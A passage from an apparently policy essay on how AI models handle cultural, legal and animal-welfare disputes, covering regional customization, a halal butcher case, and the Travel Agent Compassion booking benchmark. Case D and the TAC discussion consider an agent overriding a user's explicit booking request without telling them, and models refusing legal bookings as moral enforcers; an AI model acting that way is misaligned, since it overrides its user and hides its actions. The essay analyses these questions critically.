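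This argument supports following a country's laws much more than adopting its majority's moral opinions. When Flemish legislators voted on what slaughterhouses must do, they weren't deciding what an assistant should tell people to think. The argument is also weak for countries without free elections. A model that follows the UAE monarchy's political line may please the government, but that isn't evidence that the public chose that line.

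A more practical reason to adapt a model is to comply with local law. A company that refuses to follow a country's law may have to leave, and its users there would lose the other things the model does for them. Whether staying is worth the compromise depends on the law. A requirement to mention a slaughter ban is harmless, but a requirement to conceal attacks on people accused of smuggling cattle could endanger users.

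Customization can also fit people better, but the gain depends on how much people within each country agree. Suppose that 60% of users in one country and 40% in another want recipes to mention how the animal lived. If the countries have equal numbers of users, using the same default in both suits half of them. Building a separate default for each country raises that to 60%, which still leaves 40% with a default they don't want.

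Now suppose that 95% of users in one country want pork among their menu suggestions and only 5% in the other do. Giving each country its own default then suits 95% of users, compared with half under a shared default. Regional settings are much more useful for this kind of question than for views on farmed animals, which vary mostly within countries. Even for pork, a model needs the regional setting only until the user states a preference.

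### Minorities, censorship and changing norms

Borders rarely match cultures. A single setting for India that avoided beef would apply the preferences of many Hindus in Gujarat to Christians in Kerala, which has no general ban on cow slaughter. Settings for smaller regions would help a little, but Gujarat has Muslims and Kerala has vegetarians, so some people would always get a setting based on their neighbours' preferences.

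Models adapted to a religion can also create minorities among their users. Zetrix planned to launch NurAI first in Malaysia, Indonesia and Brunei, where most Muslims follow the Shafi'i school of Islamic law, and to add other schools later, according to The Sun's *Zetrix AI to promote use of NurAI to global Muslim population*. Shafi'i jurists generally permit eating squid, while Hanafi jurists traditionally permit only fish among sea animals. A Hanafi user who asks a model advertised for Islamic guidance whether they can eat squid could therefore get an answer that is correct only for Shafi'i Muslims.

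Supporters of customization can reply that a worldwide default also imposes a majority's preferences on minorities, and that this majority may live on another continent. Evaluators found a Western framing in GPT-5's answers, which supports this argument. Users can also override a regional default, which makes it less oppressive than a law. But they can do this only if they know the default exists, and a Christian in Kerala whose model never suggests a beef dish may not guess why. A company that uses regional defaults should at least show them in the settings and let users turn them off.

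Governments may also describe censorship as respect for culture. Albergotti imagines a country that bans promoting LGBTQ+ content, where ChatGPT might tell someone who asks about gay rights that the request breaks local law. A government could use the same reasoning to suppress criticism of a slaughter method or a hunt. The notice OpenAI requires would help, because users who know something is missing can look elsewhere.

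Such notices work better with some methods than others. A filter that removes a paragraph can trigger a notice. But a model trained only on approved accounts of cow protection may never write that paragraph, so the filter would have nothing to remove and no notice would appear. People would have to compare the model's answers with those of a model trained elsewhere to find what was left out.

In OpenAI's example about China, the approved answer to a question about Tiananmen Square describes the massacre and notes that China censors discussion of it, while the rejected answer reads like a travel brochure. Even a respectful-sounding answer about India's cattle laws would have the same fault as the rejected one if it explained reverence for the cow but left out the vigilante attacks.

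Albergotti thinks governments will find AI models harder to control than social media, partly because people can run open models on their own devices. That offers some protection to determined users, but most people will probably keep whichever assistant is provided by their phone or school.

Regional settings can also preserve opinions that people are abandoning. In South Korea, approval of eating dog fell by about three points a year between 2015 and 2022. A model that used four-year-old data during that period would have overstated approval by roughly 11 points. It might also have slowed the change by giving young Koreans the impression that dog meat was more accepted than it was. Regular surveys would reduce this problem, and worldwide defaults go out of date too. But a company with 50 regional versions has 50 sets of opinions to keep current, and it will probably neglect those for small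 regions first.

### Case C: a halal butcher in Flanders

In Case C, a halal butcher in Flanders asks for help planning slaughter without stunning. The model should treat the law, the religious rule and the plan separately, because it can be completely open about the law and the religious rule even if it cannot help with all of the plan.

Flemish law requires a reversible stun for lambs and has different rules for cattle, so the model has to explain both. It should check that these rules are current and suggest that the butcher confirm them with the Flemish authorities or a lawyer, since OpenAI asks models to provide legal information without giving definitive legal advice. The model can leave out the history of the litigation, in which the European courts upheld the stunning requirement, because the butcher doesn't need it to plan his week.

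The butcher and the authorities he trusts should interpret the religious rule. Malaysia's halal standard allows reversible stunning under certain conditions, while other Muslim authorities reject any stunning. A model made for Malaysia might confidently tell him that the stun is acceptable, even though many Belgian Muslims have roots in Morocco or Turkey and follow other schools of law. A model should describe the disagreement and tell him to ask whoever certifies his meat. It should not say that Islam permits stunning just because that would solve the legal problem.

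Helping with the plan is harder. OpenAI's root-level rule requires the model to refuse to give guidance that facilitates illegal behaviour, even if it would give the same information in another context. Mowshowitz says the October 2026 version puts more emphasis on this purpose of root rules. The model may still explain the law and suggest alternatives without shaming the user. If his intentions are unclear, it should assume the best and not question him about them to decide whether to refuse.

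The butcher's request is ambiguous. He may not know the rule for lambs, or he may mean cattle and plan to stun them after the cut. He may also intend to use a slaughterhouse in the Brussels region, which kept the religious exception. Asking which animals he has and where he will slaughter them is reasonable, because the right plan depends on the answers.

| What the butcher asks | What the model should do |
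|---|---|
| What does Flemish law require? | Explain the different rules for sheep, goats and cattle |
| Does Islam allow a reversible stun? | Describe the disagreement and refer him to his certifier |
| How do Muslims traditionally slaughter a sheep? | Explain the rite, including its rules for sparing the animal distress |
| Can you schedule 40 lambs in Ghent without stunning? | Decline that plan and offer one with reversible stunning |
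| How do I keep the inspector from noticing? | Refuse |
| Can you plan the same work in Brussels? | Help if the exception still applies, including with restraint and checks for consciousness |
| Can you help me ask the minister to restore the exception? | Write the strongest honest letter it can |

The model can decline the unlawful plan and still give him most of what he needs, because a legal halal slaughter with a reversible stun also requires a sharp knife, calm handling, good restraint and enough time for the animal to bleed. If he has given no more detail, the model could reply, "Flanders requires a reversible stun for sheep and goats, and allows cattle to be stunned right after the cut. Muslim authorities disagree about the reversible stun, so it's best to check with your certifier. If you tell me which animals you have, I'll plan the day around a legal method."

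The butcher may think the law is unjust, and people who value religious freedom may object to a company helping to enforce it. This is a reasonable objection, because a model that always upholds the law will sometimes uphold a bad one. But the model can still help him challenge the law, or slaughter where the exception applies. The same rule would stop the model from helping an animal rights activist plan a break-in at his slaughterhouse.

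If the butcher moves the work to Brussels, the model's practical help changes because the law is different, but its account of what a lamb feels should stay the same. EU law requires slaughterers who don't stun sheep or cattle to restrain them mechanically, and to check that each animal is unconscious before releasing it. The model should include both steps in the plan even if he doesn't ask about animal welfare.

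## How do the three policies compare on the same cases?

The advice for the halal butcher combines all three policies. Applying each policy alone to all four cases makes it easier to see what each one contributes.

Users want a model to be useful, and everyone has reason to want its facts to be accurate. Minorities want it to serve them as well as it serves the majority. Developers need to be able to predict what it will do, and companies want to stay within the law. A policy should also resist misuse, both by users who lie about themselves and by governments that want to hide something. Animals can't ask for anything, but what happens to them should matter too.

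In this table, the fixed default is a balanced description of the main views, together with a few cheap precautions for animals.

| Case | Deference to user context | Fixed default | Regional customization |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: beef curry in Gujarat | The full recipe | The same recipe as anywhere else, with no note on the law | The recipe with a note on which meat is legal |
| B: is it wrong to eat dog? | The main views, or a different verdict for each user if the model defers to its guesses | The same main views in every language | The same views with local law first, or a different verdict in each country if the model follows opinion |
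| C: halal butcher in Flanders | A plan without stunning, which is illegal for lambs | The same plan as in a country that allows the rite | A plan with a reversible stun |
| D: holiday with an elephant ride | Books the ride | Books it after a sentence about the elephants that every user gets | Books it where the ride and its sale are legal |

Deference is the most useful policy when users have said what they want, and it serves minorities well for the same reason. It is also the easiest to misuse, because a model can't check whether someone who claims a religious duty has one. A fixed default is the most predictable and protects accuracy best, but it doesn't account for the law in cases A and C. Regional customization gets the law right but serves local minorities worst.

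No policy is reliably best for animals. How they fare depends more on what the default contains than on whether the company varies it. We also can't add up the scores to find a winner, because we would have to decide how much an elephant's welfare counts against a user's convenience, which is one of the things people disagree about.

### The Travel Agent Compassion test

In Cases A to C, the user reads an answer and decides what to do, but in Case D the model spends the money itself. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* describes Travel Agent Compassion (TAC), a test of what models do in that position.

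The model gets tools for searching a catalogue, reading the details, checking dates and buying tickets. A user names a destination and an interest, such as elephants, and never mentions animal welfare. The model has six to eight experiences to choose from. Two or three involve what the researchers class as exploitation, such as riding, racing, fighting or captive performances. The researchers wrote one of those two or three to be the closest match to the request. For a user who wants an "authentic Sevillano cultural spectacle", for example, the model could book a bullfight or a flamenco show.

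There are 13 scenarios, each in four versions. The researchers swapped prices and ratings and reversed the order of the list, so that a cheap ticket or a place at the top couldn't explain the results. They ran every version three times on each of ten models, for 156 attempts per model.

An agent that picked at random would avoid the harmful options 65% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 avoided them 64.7% of the time, and the other nine models between 19% and 40%, with GPT-5.5 among the lowest at 19%.

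Comparing the models with chance makes them look worse than they are. An agent that always booked the closest match would score about 0%, so even a model that scored 19% was sometimes steered away from the harmful option. Chance is also a poor standard because a travel agent that picked at random would be useless. The researchers acknowledge that their test can't distinguish indifference to animals from attention to the request, and they plan to find out what human travel agents would book.

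TAC then changed only the company the model worked for. When the model's instructions described a travel brand that cares about "the people, animals, and places" a trip touches, scores rose by 17 to 77 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 94%, while GPT-4.1 reached 54%. The instructions didn't name any activity to avoid, so most of the models could evidently recognize the problem but didn't act on it by default. Some of the gain may reflect a general readiness to follow instructions. If so, a brand that celebrated bullfighting might lower scores, but TAC doesn't test this.

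Scores also varied widely between activities. On average, models avoided a dolphin swim in Hawaii 83% of the time but a marine park in Orlando 1%. They avoided elephant rides in Thailand 45% of the time and camel rides in Morocco 2%. Avoidance rates were also near zero for horse-drawn carriages in New York and the Melbourne Cup horse race. The models therefore weren't simply holding foreign customs to a stricter standard.

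The researchers suspect that models hesitate most over activities that campaigners have made notorious. They measured what share of the news, searches and Wikipedia text about each activity concerned animal welfare, and found that this share had a correlation of 0.58 with the scores. With only 13 scenarios, that is suggestive at best. If they are right, how a model treats an animal depends partly on how much publicity its species and location have attracted, which is hard to defend on any moral view.

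TAC's scoring also limits what it can show about a good agent. Inspect Evals' *TAC*, the documentation for the version in a collection of tests run by the UK's AI Security Institute, says that only the last purchase counts. An agent that explains how elephants are trained and then books the ride the user still wants gets zero. An agent that books something else without telling the user gets full marks, as does one that buys nothing. Faunalytics' *CompassionBench*, which introduces a public leaderboard for such tests, asks whether a model will point out the welfare problem "or just book the tickets". TAC fails a model that books the tickets, whether or not it pointed out the problem first.

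### Case D: should the agent book the elephant ride?

TAC's users leave the choice to the agent, so it can reasonably pick a sanctuary without discussing it. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec tells models to assume that users have a weak preference for kindness unless there is evidence to the contrary, and someone who says they love elephants probably has a stronger one. But the user in Case D has asked for a ride, so booking a sanctuary instead would override an explicit request. Doing so without telling the user would be worse, since they might find out only on arrival.

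Many tourists don't know that elephant trainers often take calves from their mothers and use pain to make the calves accept riders. The people who book these rides tend to like elephants, so some would want to know this before they pay. There is still a fair case for booking the ride without comment, because it is legal in Thailand, the user asked for it, and an agent that comments on elephants could go on to comment on flights and steak dinners.

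OpenAI's own rules give some support for telling them. The 2025 Spec lists ticket purchases among an agent's side effects, and says the model should be open about consequences that a request doesn't clearly imply. In the October 2026 version, minimizing harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, according to Newsroom America. Neither version specifies whether consequences for an elephant count.

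The agent can mention the problem without sending an extra message. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a business trip to London, and the agent summarizes the dates, hotel and budget before it spends anything. A similar summary could mention the elephants and offer an alternative: "The ride is available on Tuesday. Elephants used for riding often go through harsh training, and there's a sanctuary nearby where visitors only watch them. Which would you like?" Before suggesting the sanctuary, the agent should check that it doesn't offer rides, because some places that call themselves sanctuaries do.

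If the user chooses the ride, the agent should book it and not raise the subject again. OpenAI warns that too many requests for confirmation teach people to approve everything automatically. Luong and colleagues make a similar distinction in their scoring rules for MANTA. A model earns credit for raising animal welfare when asked about purchasing policy, but not for lecturing someone who wants to season chicken soup. Booking a ride is closer to the purchasing question, since the agent is about to pay for the treatment in question.

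The 2025 Spec bars models from acting as enforcers of morality, which counts against refusing to book an elephant ride. Someone who thinks the rides are seriously cruel will object that a decent human agent wouldn't sell one, and that an AI agent shouldn't either. The rule has a good reason behind it, though. A model that refuses legal bookings on moral grounds could also refuse to book a trip to a country whose government it had learned to condemn, and the user would then depend on the moral views of whoever trained it.

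A travel company is in a better position to refuse, because it can publish a policy and customers can go elsewhere. TravelPulse's *Major Travel Companies Continue Failing Animals* reports that Expedia stopped selling some animal tickets after a campaign by the charity World Animal Protection. Expedia's score in the charity's ratings rose from 22% in 2020 to 64%. Outsiders can also check such a policy. For its ratings, the charity had independent researchers search companies' public websites for tickets to captive-wildlife venues, according to World Animal Protection's *Which travel companies are still failing wildlife?*. An agent working for a company with such a policy should decline to book the ride and say that the company doesn't sell it.

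The three policies would handle the booking differently:

- **Deference to user context:** The agent books the ride, but asks first if something the user has said points the other way, such as a saved remark about avoiding circuses with animals.
- **Fixed default:** Every user gets the sentence about training. To be consistent, the agent also has to mention the welfare of camels in Morocco and carriage horses in New York where there are similar concerns.
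- **Regional customization:** The agent has to check the law where the customer buys the trip as well as where the elephant lives. In 2023 the UK Parliament passed a law that lets ministers ban the sale, in England and Northern Ireland, of specified low-welfare animal activities abroad.

A fixed default, where the model adds one sentence and suggests an alternative, seems the best of these, as long as the user has the final say. But it can also take income from elephant keepers, many of whom live on what tourists pay. When tourism collapsed in 2020, owners in Thailand struggled to feed their elephants. A sanctuary that employs keepers is therefore a better alternative than a trip with no elephants.

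Some agents cannot consult the user before buying. TAC's neutral version runs inside an automated checkout, where a warning could reach the user only after the purchase. In such cases, the developer should decide in advance whether to sell animal rides, and the agent should prefer refundable tickets.

### Combining the policies in layers

Since each policy does well on different criteria, a company could assign each one the questions it suits. Part of this structure already exists in OpenAI's chain of command, but a version that took animals into account might look like this:

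| Layer | What it would contain | Who should set it |
|---|---|---|
| A few fixed rules | No false claims about animal pain presented as fact, and no help with cruelty that serves no serious purpose | The company, publicly and with outside review |
| Balanced defaults | The main views on contested practices, and cheap precautions such as killing a crab quickly | The company, after consulting a broad public |
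| User choice | Diet, religion, and any perspective the user wants the model to argue from | The user |
| Regional changes | Local law, with a notice whenever the law makes the model leave something out | Legislators and courts |

The layers sometimes conflict. In Case C, the butcher's plan has to comply with Flemish law, while he decides which religious authority to follow.

A conflict between the law and the fixed rules is harder to handle. A government might require models to say that slaughter without stunning is painless, or forbid them to say it. Users can't resolve this conflict, and a model shouldn't have to resolve it during a conversation. The company's leaders must decide whether to comply, withhold the answer and notify users, or leave the country, and they should explain their decision publicly.

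Developers can also come into conflict with users. A company that organizes hunting trips may reasonably tell its agent not to bring up animal welfare. But if a customer asks how long a wounded deer takes to die, the agent should answer truthfully or say that it can't discuss the question.

Fixed rules can also conflict. Under the 2025 Spec, a model should default to inaction when two root rules conflict. That is sensible for a booking, but suppose a company had root rules against helping anyone kill an animal and against prolonging an animal's suffering. A farmer with a badly injured sheep, hours from the nearest vet, would get no help, and the sheep would suffer longer. This is a reason to have few fixed rules and word them narrowly.

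Deciding which layer a practice belongs in is perhaps the most contentious step. The Yengeni family's bull suffers for a purpose that the family considers serious and some critics don't. If the ritual is classed as gratuitous cruelty, a fixed rule applies, but if it is classed as contested, the decision is left to the family. A company's staff currently make these classifications. They could publish the borderline cases and invite objections from the communities concerned and from animal welfare scientists.

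Moving a principle between layers can matter as much as rewriting it. As Mowshowitz noted, OpenAI moved its principle on side effects from root to user level. This means that a user can now tell an agent to stop warning them.

The concern for animals that Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained into a model faded with later training, so a company that gave its model fixed written rules would need to retest whether the model followed them after any further training.

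### When should a model guess, and when should it ask?

The layers leave open how far a model should act on guesses about a user's values. The answer depends on how often it guesses wrongly and what each mistake costs. Let q be the share of users whose values the model guesses wrongly. Let G be what a user gains, compared with the default, from a correct guess, and L what a user loses from a wrong one. Guessing is better than the default when

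(1 − q) × G > q × L, or equivalently q < G / (G + L)

The model could also ask the user. If everyone answers, each user gains G minus C, where C is the annoyance of being asked. Asking is then better than guessing when q is greater than C / (G + L).

Here are some invented numbers, with C set at 1:

| Task | G | L | Guessing beats the default if | Asking beats guessing if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting recipes | 2 | 2 | Under 50% of guesses are wrong | Over 25% are wrong |
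| Booking a holiday | 2 | 18 | Under 10% are wrong | Over 5% are wrong |

Suppose the model guesses wrongly for 20% of users. For recipes, guessing gains 1.2 units per user (0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2), slightly more than the 1 unit from asking. For holidays, guessing loses 2 units per user (0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 18), so the model should ask. The same accuracy can be high enough for leaving pork out of a list of dinner ideas but far too low for buying tickets.

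The average can hide which users the mistakes harm. If the 20% all belong to one religion, guessing about recipes still looks better on average, but members of that religion lose 2 units every time. A company that wants to respect minorities should therefore check the error rate for each group and stop guessing about any group whose rate is too high.

The formula also counts only effects on users. Suppose a tenth of the people who read the sentence about elephants switch to the sanctuary. Showing it to 1,000 people then causes 1,000 units of annoyance and prevents 100 rides. The sentence is worth including for the elephants' sake alone if each ride does more than 10 units of harm. People who disagree about animals will disagree about how much harm a ride does, though few would put it at zero.

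### Euthanasia, alcohol and blasphemy

Whether these conclusions apply to other disputes depends on who is affected, how much the law varies, and how much of the disagreement is about facts.

| Issue | Affected third party | Legal divide | Factual dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of animals | Yes, and it can't speak for itself | Yes, even between regions of one country | Some, such as what a crab feels |
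| Euthanasia | Partly; the patient usually consents, but relatives, doctors and people who fear pressure to die are affected | Yes; the Netherlands and Canada allow it under conditions, and most countries don't | Yes, mainly about whether safeguards work |
| Alcohol | Often, including drinkers' families and the victims of drunk drivers | Yes; most countries allow it, while Kuwait bans it and Gujarat largely does | Little about heavy drinking, more about light drinking |
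| Blasphemy | Disputed; many believers feel wronged, and people accused of it may face violence | Yes; Pakistan's law allows the death penalty, while Irish voters chose in 2018 to remove the offence from their constitution | Little |

OpenAI gives euthanasia as an example of a question that calls for a balanced description. This policy suits euthanasia better than beef, because patients, doctors and disabled people can all read the model's answer and object to it. But some patients, such as people with advanced dementia, can no longer speak for themselves. As with animals, somebody else has to judge what is good for them, and a balanced summary of other people's opinions may leave out their interests. A model also needs a safeguard here that it doesn't need in the animal cases, because a person who asks about euthanasia may be thinking of suicide.

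Deference works most easily for alcohol. A model can leave wine out of recipes for a user who says they don't drink, but it shouldn't guess from a user's name that they don't. If a user in Gujarat wants to buy wine for a stew, it can mention the law, as it would for beef. Drinking can hurt other people, but they can vote for laws against drunk driving, so they depend much less than animals do on the model to consider them.

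Changing a model's behavior by region only when the law requires it is much riskier for blasphemy than for animals. Unlike most laws about animals, blasphemy laws restrict what people say, and a model that followed them everywhere they applied might be unable to explain the case against them. A company would have to decide how much of that case its model should leave out so that the company could keep operating in a country. The model could still warn a user in Pakistan that posting a joke about the Prophet could lead to prosecution or a mob attack, which is useful to know whatever the user thinks of the joke.
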